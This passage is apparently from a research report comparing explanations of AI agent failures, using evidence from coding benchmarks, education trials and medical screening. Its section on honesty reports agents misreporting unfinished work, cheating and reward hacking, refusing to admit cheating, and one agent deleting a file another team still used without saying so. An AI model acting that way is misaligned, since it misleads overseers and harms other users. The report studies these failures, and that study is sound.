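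Courts also put a monetary value on breaches of duty, but they don't let people pay to escape the duty. Suppose a broker steers a client towards a flat that costs the client $1,000 more than it should and earns the broker a secret commission of $5,000. If the broker only had to repay the client's loss, the broker would still make $4,000 from being disloyal. Agency law can make the broker give up the commission too, so that the broker gains nothing from the breach.

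Companies can count breaches as well. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines trustworthiness as a promiser's record of keeping a specific promise, as judged by the person who received it. A bank could calculate this from its log. The count is useful for an audit but less useful as a target. If an agent goes from breaking 10 of 100 promises to breaking 1 of 20, its failure rate halves, but perhaps only because it gave vague answers to 80 customers who wanted a firm date.

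Another option is to treat the duty as a limit on what the agent may do. Training would then look for the policy that maximises the usual score J(π), subject to

C(π) ≤ d

where C(π) is the expected share of promises broken and d is the most the bank will accept. This looks different from a penalty, but often isn't. Under standard conditions, some penalty for each breach would lead to the same policy. With d at one in a thousand, the agent can still choose which customers to let down, and will choose those whose promises are the most costly to keep.

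A rule that applies to every case avoids this. The bank's software could prevent Ana's case from being closed until somebody has phoned her or she has agreed to another time. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that prohibitions make better training targets than preferences, because what makes an answer "better" depends on too many interacting factors to specify completely. Prohibitions work well for confidentiality. They work less well for promises, because a rule can keep Ana's case open but can't make an employee available to phone her. The software also has to recognise that the agent made a promise, which is the difficulty the checkability view starts from.

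Defenders of the obligation view are right that an average score can hide a wrong to one person. But a company doesn't have to train or run its agent on an average alone. It can also use rules to enforce many duties without deciding how much satisfaction each one is worth, which weakens the obligation view as a prediction about AI.

### Who owes the duty?

Whether an AI system can be loyal matters less if the duty belongs to the firm that deploys it. When the bank's agent promises Ana a call, she has a claim against the bank, much as Air Canada was held responsible for what its assistant told a passenger. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* likewise assigns ultimate responsibility for an agent to its owner. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, warn that describing AI models as agents in their own right can help companies shift blame onto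 the models.

Placing the duty on the firm answers much of the argument about deterrence, because a bank has money and a reputation to lose. But the bank can keep its promises only if it knows what its agent said and the agent does its part, just as a shop depends on its staff to honour a refund policy.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several firms shape the agent. One may train the model, another run it, and a third write its instructions. An injured customer may not be able to show whose decision caused the harm. Cheong and colleagues suggest making firms liable for some kinds of harm without proof of fault, and shifting the burden of proof to whoever controls the evidence. They also want agents to record when a provider's rules override a user's instructions, and builders to tell users plainly that the product has no duty of loyalty to them.

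A personal shopping agent raises a different problem, because its provider may have a conflict of interest. If the provider earns a commission from sellers, making the provider responsible helps only if the law or the contract obliges it to put the user first. This conflict would exist even if the agent did exactly what its provider intended.

### Where the three views part

All three views can explain why an agent breaks a promise, but they differ on when it will do so and what would make it stop.

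| | Checkability view | Capability view | Obligation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are broken promises most common? | Where nobody could check them during training | In long or confusing cases, whether or not the breach pays | Where breaking the promise raises the score |
| What does a more capable model change, with no new training on promises? | Little, where nobody checks | It breaks fewer promises of every kind | It breaks fewer by accident, but not fewer that pay |
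| What does a penalty for each recorded breach change? | Recorded breaches fall sharply, and unrecorded ones much less | Little, because the agent was forgetting or misunderstanding | Breaches fall, except where the gain exceeds the penalty |

The most informative cases are promises that the agent can easily keep, clearly remembers, and would score higher by breaking. If the agent keeps them even when nobody is checking, that supports the capability view. If it keeps them only when there is a record, that supports the checkability view. If it breaks them despite a record whenever the gain is larger than the penalty, the obligation view is right about the problem with adding duties to a total.

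The views also differ on a moral question that these tests can't settle. Suppose a bank's AI agent breaks a few promises to customers a year, and each time helps more people than it lets down. Someone who judges by totals would say the bank had done well, while a defender of the obligation view would say it had wronged those customers and still owed them something.

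## Do AI failures concentrate in what automated tests leave out?

Software is the best place to look for an answer, because the same code can be graded in two ways. In automated scoring, a program grades the code, usually by running tests. In holistic review, a competent person decides whether the code as a whole is acceptable. If AI fails mainly where no program can check, a lot of AI-written code that passes its tests should still fail holistic review.

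When reviewers look only at code that passed the tests, every fault they find is one the tests missed, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. So to judge whether AI failures concentrate in what tests leave out, it matters how human code fares in the same review and what kinds of fault the reviewers find. Readability is hard to test automatically, but a better test would have caught code that gives wrong answers.

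### Working code that nobody would accept yet

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described an experiment in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had already completed the tasks, taking 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests for them. METR ran those tests on the agent's code without showing them to the agent, and the code passed 38% of the time.

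METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand. None of them, including the four that had passed all the tests, was ready to go into the project without substantial extra work.

| Fault | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
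| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Submissions that passed the tests had almost as many problems with documentation and formatting as those that failed. But only four submissions passed, so a different result for one of them would change any of that group's percentages by 25 points.

Programs routinely detect some of these faults, such as formatting and type errors, in seconds, but the tests METR used didn't look for them. The experiment therefore only partly supports the checkability view. It suggests that AI failed where the tests had no check, even if someone could have written one.

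METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable. For the four submissions that had passed the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes. METR calls these estimates very rough. Still, 26 minutes is a third of the time the original developers took, which may help explain why AI slowed experienced developers down in METR's earlier trial.

The two projects have hundreds of contributors and unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic agent with little tuning. METR also saw the agent make partial progress on documentation and quality, so these abilities may have been improving too, but later than the others.

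### What maintainers would accept

In a larger study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. The patches were for SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark based on real software problems, and the great majority had passed its tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch. It also asked them to ignore whether a patch included its own tests, which made the standard easier for the models to meet.

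The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Review is partly subjective, so METR treated 68% as the baseline and divided every acceptance rate by it.

Suppose 58% of a model's patches pass the tests and maintainers accept 23%, a gap of 35 percentage points. But maintainers would accept only 68% of a set of patches as good as the human ones, so the adjusted acceptance rate is 23 / 0.68, or about 34%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points. METR's actual average gaps were 34.9 points before adjustment and 24.2 after it.

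This adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they do accept some bad patches, the adjusted rate overstates the models' performance. On the other hand, people usually revise their patches after a review, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR warns against reading the study as a fair comparison between AI and humans.

Many rejections concerned code quality, such as ignoring a project's conventions. Other patches were rejected because they broke other parts of the software or didn't solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests. Valid patches rarely failed the tests. When maintainers looked at patches that had failed, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. High test scores therefore overstated how often the code worked, even apart from its quality.

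The kinds of failure also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more patches that passed the tests without doing what they were mainly meant to do. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the improvement was mostly in code quality, which SWE-bench's tests didn't measure. This fits the capability view, but it doesn't rule out the checkability view, since Anthropic may have found another way to train for quality.

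The two views differ more clearly about the trend. If AI improves mainly at what developers can check, the gap between test scores and acceptance should widen. METR did find that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the test score. METR considers this weak evidence, and the newest model it tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is far behind today's best.

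METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. There is good evidence of a gap, at least for those models, but its cause is uncertain.

### Errors that a better test would catch

How much the tests leave out depends on who wrote them and for what purpose. In *Take It From Here* (2026), agents took over existing software projects. In one part of the experiment, 184 of 219 submissions built correctly and passed the checks on older features, but failed the test of the change the agent was supposed to make. A manager who relied only on the build and the checks on older features would have approved all 184. The failures weren't a matter of taste, since one more test exposed them.

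*AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents, then graded the results on cases the builders had not seen. The builders often produced agents that fitted the visible cases but failed on the rest. This is close to what the checkability view predicts, because the builders did best where they could check their work. But a lack of skill could also explain the failures, since a more careful builder could have made up more cases and tested on them.

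AI agents sometimes fail the tested part of a job and do the rest well. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) gave teams of agents 250 software problems to solve while following a required process. Each agent had access to a different person's files and authority, and the team had to respect the limits that each person set. The strongest team fixed 35.2% of the problems. Of the runs in which a leading team completed the required process, 63% to 81% still delivered a patch that failed the tests.

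These teams followed the process but delivered broken code. This favours the capability view, because if AI failed mainly at dealing with people, one would expect teams to skip the process and deliver working code. The result is only limited evidence about obligations, though, because it is much easier to check whether a team completed a required step than whether it treated a colleague fairly.

### How much comes from all-or-nothing grading?

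In SWE-CoWork, a benchmark of simulated software companies, the two best models passed about 63% of the tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Both numbers come from automated tests, since an assignment counts as complete when all its tests pass. The gap is therefore between doing most of a job and doing all of it, rather than between what tests measure and what people want.

The assignments are large. According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), the reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines of code on average, spread over 60 files, and failing a single test means failing the assignment. GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7. A human programmer with the same eight hours might not complete many either.

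Opus 5.5's failures look mostly like poor follow-through. It usually directed its first question to the right colleague, but in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never returned to the question. In 56% of the failed tests that could be matched to a requirement, the agent knew about the requirement but implemented it wrongly. A program could have checked all of this work, so the result favours the capability view. However, an AI model played the colleagues, and real ones might have reminded the agent.

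A Snorkel AI leaderboard shows the effect of strict grading by applying looser and stricter rules to the same runs. The benchmark follows code through successive stages of a project. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest listed effort, solved 69% of the stages under the "core" rule and 16% under the "strict" rule. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 74% and 14%, respectively. The choice of rule therefore accounts for a difference of more than 50 points for each model.

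Whether a run should have to pass every check depends on who will use the work. Stripe, a payments company, tested coding agents on connecting software to its payment system. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports an average score of 78.1%, although only 29.4% of runs passed every check. If one failed check means a shop charges some customers twice, the shop should care about the lower figure. The higher figure is a better guide to how much time the agent saves a programmer who is going to finish the job anyway.

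FrontierCode comes closer to holistic review. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and set out what they would require before merging a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some requirements are "blockers", such as correct behaviour or leaving unrelated files alone. Others, such as readability, would not necessarily stop a merge. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it earns a weighted share of the points.

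In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. That sounds dismal, but it scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. If the model used the same settings throughout, its average on the 50 easiest tasks must have been

(150 × 51.8 − 100 × 34.3) / 50 ≈ 87%

The same strict standard applied to all the tasks, so strictness alone can't explain the 13.4%. Difficulty explains much of it, as the capability view predicts. An 87% score is high for work that must pass tests and meet a maintainer's written standards for scope and quality.

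In one of the failures, the task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings that ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output is currently the same as if every line used the function. But if someone later changes the function so that warnings go to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution failed. No test of the program's current behaviour could have found the fault, because the harm depends on a future change.

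FrontierCode also shows that people can turn some judgments into checks. The graders check an agent's own tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. For style and readability, another AI model compares the code with the maintainers' criteria. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, had people try to cheat these criteria before using them. Still, the benchmark can only measure the part of the maintainers' judgment that they managed to write down.

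Newer models have also improved under strict grading. *sudo L7* (2026) tests whether agents can act like senior engineers, and an agent that misses one critical point fails the whole attempt. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts, 20 percentage points more than Claude Fable 5.1. All-or-nothing grading can exaggerate both failures and improvements, but this increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improve only on partial scores.

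On the same benchmark, a user asked Claude Opus 5.5 about splitting donations. The model built a new system for it, with 267 passing tests, although the software already had that feature. A good engineer would have pointed to the existing feature and asked what the user needed. More tests of the new system would not have helped, because the mistake was building it.

### What happens after the code is merged

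If AI code hides more faults than human code, we would expect people to repair or remove it more often later. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged changes, by people and by five coding agents, for 90 days each. No agent's code needed measurably more follow-up work per changed line than human code, and Claude Code's needed less. Projects reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. They reversed the other three agents' changes at close to the human rate.

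This is evidence against the checkability view, because maintainability is hard to test and the agents' code did not turn out worse. But the study includes only accepted changes, so reviewers may have already caught the bad ones. Developers may also give agents easier work. Few later changes can also mean that the code is rarely used, and a fault like the one in the warning function could easily stay hidden for more than 90 days.

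### Are agents more honest about their failures?

Reviewers can handle incomplete work much better when the agent admits it is incomplete. Greenblatt forecast in April 2026 that overselling and similar behaviour would probably stop being a major problem within a year, and might almost disappear. With four months of that year left, models still misreport their work on demanding projects.

In SWE-CoWork, 255 of the 826 requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as done failed their tests. The model also stopped working in 49 runs with part of the assignment unfinished, so the early quitting that Greenblatt expected to fade first has not disappeared. Neither result proves dishonesty, because an agent that has misunderstood a requirement will report it as done in good faith.

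That excuse is weaker in *AgentSWE*, where agents claimed to have completed things when their own records showed otherwise. In one *sudo L7* task, Opus 5.5 opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained. It had repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 but failed the task. *sudo L7* attributes Sonnet's wins over Opus mostly to caution about what it claimed. Overall, Sonnet passed 50.6% of attempts and Opus 46.1%, a difference that could be chance. Still, the example shows that a model can do better work than another and report it less accurately, which the capability view wouldn't lead us to expect.

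Outright cheating is now rare in some models and common in others. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.

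*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

All 20 models faced the same scenarios, so the opportunity to cheat can't by itself explain a range this wide. The models' training and abilities must matter too. The low cheating rates suggest that developers can largely remove a bad behaviour once they can detect it, as the checkability view would predict. They are much weaker evidence about misreporting. Opus 5.5 cheated in about one run in 25 on Gray Swan's test, yet nearly a third of its completion reports in SWE-CoWork were wrong. The tasks were very different,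 so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who saw only the first would probably trust the model's reports too much.

Low cheating rates also depend on the circumstances. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

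Greenblatt's more cautious forecast could still come true, especially if we count only cheating by the best models. Overselling looks unlikely to nearly disappear by April 2027. The false reports in SWE-CoWork are harder to explain with the checkability view than his own examples were, because they concern requirements that a program could test.

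## Do short-run results predict long-run ones in learning, work and health?

A programmer can check a coding agent's report by running tests, but a school that gives its students a chatbot has to wait until next year to learn whether they remember more mathematics. A hospital may need years to learn whether a new way of reading scans helps patients. Both usually rely on surrogate outcomes, such as practice scores or the number of tumours found. Doctors have used surrogates for decades, and their bad choices have sometimes led to patients' deaths.

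### Heart drugs that passed the early test

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. This was the rationale for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), according to *Reactive oxygen species-targeted therapeutic interventions for atrial fibrillation*, a review of heart-rhythm treatments. According to the trial's report, *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), the researchers included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly gave each one a drug or a placebo.

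NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs would have looked successful if judged only by their effect on heartbeats. Non-fatal problems, such as further heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, so tracking them would not have revealed the extra deaths either.

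A later review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors applied this result too widely, to patients with heart conditions that CAST did not study. Evidence that a surrogate failed, like evidence that it worked, comes from particular treatments and patients and may not apply to others.

### When an early result can stand in for a later one

The standard condition for a good surrogate comes from the statistician Ross Prentice, who published it in 1989:

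W ⊥ Y | S

W is the treatment, S is the surrogate and Y is the final outcome. The formula means that once S is known, W doesn't help to predict Y. If this had been true in CAST, two patients with equally few extra beats would have had the same chance of survival whether or not they were taking a drug, and the drugs would have reduced deaths. Since deaths rose, the drugs must also have affected patients in some other way.

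A surrogate can mislead even if the treatment affects the outcome only through it. Keen students tend to practise more and do better in exams, so keenness partly explains why practice predicts exam results. If a school makes everyone practise more, results will probably improve less than the prediction suggests. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes like keenness can lead researchers to overestimate long-run benefits. They can even produce a "surrogate paradox", in which the early measure improves and the later outcome gets worse.

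In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures because one rarely captures everything a treatment does. They use older records to predict the final outcome from these measures, then compare the average prediction for people who received the treatment with the average for those who didn't. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra point goes with a rise in the percentage of students who finish high school, by 0.5 percentage points for mathematics and 1 for reading. The predicted effect of smaller classes is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or 4 percentage points.

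This works if the treatment was assigned randomly (or as good as randomly), if the early measures together meet Prentice's condition, and if they predict the final outcome equally well in the old records and the new experiment. Prentice's condition might not hold for smaller classes, because they may also teach children self-control that helps them later but doesn't show up in their test scores.

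Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme. They set aside the nine-year results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, using records from three other sites. The predictions came close to the real effects. For employment, they were also more precise than the nine-year results, with standard errors 35% smaller, because the index excludes much of what happens to people later for unrelated reasons.

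How early measures are combined can matter a lot. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) combined them into a surrogate index to estimate the effect of a company's marketing on revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. But when the researchers chose which customers to target by maximising revenue over the first one to six months, they did no detectably better than the company's existing approach.

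Online companies have had the most practice at predicting long-run results from short-run ones, because large ones run at least 10,000 experiments a year and most last two weeks or less. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. They largely agreed that effects may grow or shrink over time but rarely change direction. Across 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

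That is reassuring about ordinary product changes, but two months is fairly short for a long-run result, and the companies mostly tracked business results such as whether people came back. They also tend to stop experiments that go very badly, so they have less evidence about how harmful changes develop.

The exceptions often involve quality. When Microsoft deliberately made its Bing search results worse, people at first put more effort into their searches, which could look like higher engagement, and then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Another exception arises when a company targets the surrogate. If people who are active after 7 days are usually still active after 60, a team may send everyone a notification on day 7. More people will then be active on day 7, but that activity will no longer predict activity on day 60 very well. Sigerson and colleagues therefore doubt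 that a surrogate validated on one kind of change will work for another.

### Better practice, worse exams

Students who practise with AI help can fail to learn from the practice, even within a single lesson. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of two mathematics tutors based on GPT-4, conducted with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with a plain chatbot, a tutoring version that gave hints, or only their notes and textbook.

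| Help during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutoring version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The scores for the AI groups are the average without AI plus the estimated effect of each tutor. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores but barely changed exam scores.

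Suppose the school had predicted the exam results from past records in which every 10 extra points in practice went with 5 extra points in the exam. It would have expected gains of about 7 points from the plain chatbot and 18 from the tutoring version. Asking the students would not have corrected these predictions, because those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

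Bastani and colleagues found no sign that the plain chatbot taught students bad methods. It gave the right answer only about half the time, but its errors of logic on a practice problem did not appear to lower scores on the matching exam problem. Students most often just asked for the answer and apparently copied it without following the reasoning.

The tutoring version's instructions included the correct solution, common mistakes identified by teachers, and a rule against giving away the full solution. Students sent it more messages, and more of them tried the problems themselves or asked for help with a particular step. This version was both more accurate and less likely to give answers, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of these two differences.

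Newer experiments suggest that the AI's accuracy wasn't the main problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems and gave some of the adults an AI assistant that already had the right answers. They then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the assistant solved 57%, while people who had worked alone solved 74%. Those who had used the assistant also skipped more problems.

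However, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the assistant could have helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. They fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap was smaller, with the AI group solving 71% and the group without AI solving 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the AI group, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. This doesn't prove that hints are safer, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group without AI, so people who made different choices about using it probably differed in other ways too.

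Programmers learning on the job show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

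The four engineers who left all the coding to the AI were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Two others had the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are too small to draw conclusions from, so the difference is only a hypothesis to test.

People may not need every skill that they lose by using AI. Few worry that calculators have weakened their long division, and a programmer who always has AI may never need to write Trio code alone. But the engineers' largest deficit was in debugging, which they would need to catch the AI's mistakes. If many junior staff learn this way, the supply of expert checkers could shrink, as Catalini and colleagues assume in their economic model. The quiz came right after the task, though, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not predict skill in the longer term.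 The Turkish exams also followed practice within the same session. These trials show that AI can reduce what people learn from an exercise, but they don't show how much people will know after a year of using it.

Better designs may improve learning as well as prevent harm. In a newer classroom trial described by Knowledge at Wharton, every student had an AI tutor. For half of them, an algorithm chose the order of problems based on how they were doing. Their exam scores were 0.15 standard deviations higher than those of students who got the usual order, from easy to hard. Since both groups had the tutor, the trial shows the benefit of personalised practice but doesn't compare AI tutoring with none. In a KQED interview, the developer of a Harvard physics tutor credits its success partly to making it reveal one step at a time.

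### Developers who thought they were faster

At work, people often judge AI by how much time it seems to save. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers picked 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards they still believed it had.

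METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. In February 2026, METR said that both figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed kept certain tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

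For example, suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 3 hours out of 20, or 15%. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Tasks became harder to time, because developers would start an agent on one and work on something else while they waited. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and got a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% overall in the trial, but only by choosing assumptions that favour a large effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but gives no reliable figure.

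The tools changed between these trials, so the trials don't show that a short-run slowdown turned into a long-run gain. That change also made the first result a poor guide to the following year, even if it was right about early 2025. Productivity also depends on quality, which time per task doesn't measure. Some developers said their code quality differed depending on whether they used AI, and faster work may save no time overall if someone has to redo it next year.

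METR has since turned to surveys that ask separately about speed and the value of the work. It calls them a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, flawed because people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities. The first trial also gives good reason to be cautious about developers' own estimates.

### A screening trial that waited for the missed cancers

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening is the best example of researchers checking an early success against a later result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted scans for reading by one radiologist or two and helped them find suspicious areas.

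In the early results, radiologists using the AI had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, without more false alarms, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. But some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm, and finding more of those would mean more treatment with no benefit. The AI could also have missed dangerous tumours while finding more harmless ones.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last screening. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. That is roughly 82 women compared with 93.

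The trial set out to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it succeeded. That is a very good result for a method that cuts the reading by almost half. But the trial did not establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. With so few cases, a standard calculation gives a range from about 35% fewer to nearly 20% more. Some coverage claimed a reduction anyway, including ecancer, which wrote that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

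Sensitivity, a common measure of screening, is the share of all cancers that screening finds. According to epocrates, it was significantly higher with AI than the 73.8% without. That result would have been less convincing alone, because sensitivity also rises when screening finds more harmless cancers. Suppose a programme finds 250 cancers and misses 90, for a sensitivity of 74%. If it then finds 70 more that would never have caused harm, its sensitivity rises to 78%, but just as many women discover a cancer later.

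Interval cancers are still a surrogate for what patients care about most, staying alive and well. But they are a much closer one, because each is a cancer that a woman has to deal with after a negative screening result. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) also reports that invasive interval cancers were 16% less common in the AI group, which is encouraging but based on even fewer cases.

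### What doctors find when the AI is off

MASAI compared two ways of running a clinic and didn't test whether radiologists who get used to AI become worse at reading scans without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied the same question in doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres began to use AI routinely in late 2021. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

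The researchers compared two periods and could not randomly assign doctors to get used to AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), warns that other factors may explain the drop. By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a separate study of AI-assisted colonoscopy a "reassuring signal".

Even if the drop is real, patients may be better off overall. Suppose a clinic's doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using AI. Once they are used to it, they find adenomas in 34% of patients when it is on and 22% when it is off. The clinic will find adenomas in more patients than before if it uses AI in more than half of its examinations. The lower rate without AI would be a serious problem if the system failed for a month, or if the doctors moved to a hospital without one.

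### What separates the good cases from the bad

An early result is more likely to mislead when the AI can improve the early measure without improving what it is supposed to indicate. The length of the wait doesn't explain which early results misled people, since practice scores gave the wrong impression within 90 minutes, while MASAI's early results held up over about two years. A practice score is evidence of learning only if the student did the work, and a chatbot can do the work instead. In MASAI, radiologists could not raise the number of cancers found without finding real tumours. The extra tumours might still have been harmless, but the researchers could check that by waiting.

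It also matters whether people will have the AI when the final result counts. MASAI tested radiologists and AI together both times, which is how a clinic would use them. The exams tested students alone after they had practised with AI help. Both choices are reasonable, but a good result for a person with AI is weak evidence of what that person can do without it.

The learning trials are hard to reconcile with the capability view. Liu and colleagues' assistant had the correct answer to every problem, yet people did worse after using it. A more accurate chatbot may even make copying more tempting. A more capable tutor might notice that a student was copying and switch to hints, but only if it were set up to teach, and many students would rather have the answer. The checkability view fits the results better, since schools can easily grade an unaided exam, but a product developed without those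 grades isn't optimized to improve them. Yet the tutoring version avoided most of the harm without any training on exam results. The researchers foresaw that giving away answers could harm learning, and they wrote instructions to prevent it.

The faster AI changes, the more likely it is that a long trial's final results will apply to an earlier version. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results, for version 1.7 of the software, in January 2026. A hospital that buys a later version has to assume that the results still apply. This is a reason to run a few long trials alongside many short ones, since Sigerson and colleagues report that even one long experiment can help show whether a surrogate is reliable.

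On learning, Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that companies' enormous records of what people ask AI to do can't show whether users are becoming more capable. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to separate tests of their unaided skill, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their work.

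## Do approval and engagement track what is good for users?

Most people who talk to a chatbot never get a test, such as an exam or a scan, that shows whether it helped them. Consumer AI companies rely mainly on two proxies, whether people like a response and whether they come back. Both are some evidence of quality, since people tend to dislike useless answers and abandon useless products. But people also like some things that are bad for them and return to things they wish they could quit.

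### Clicks and considered wishes

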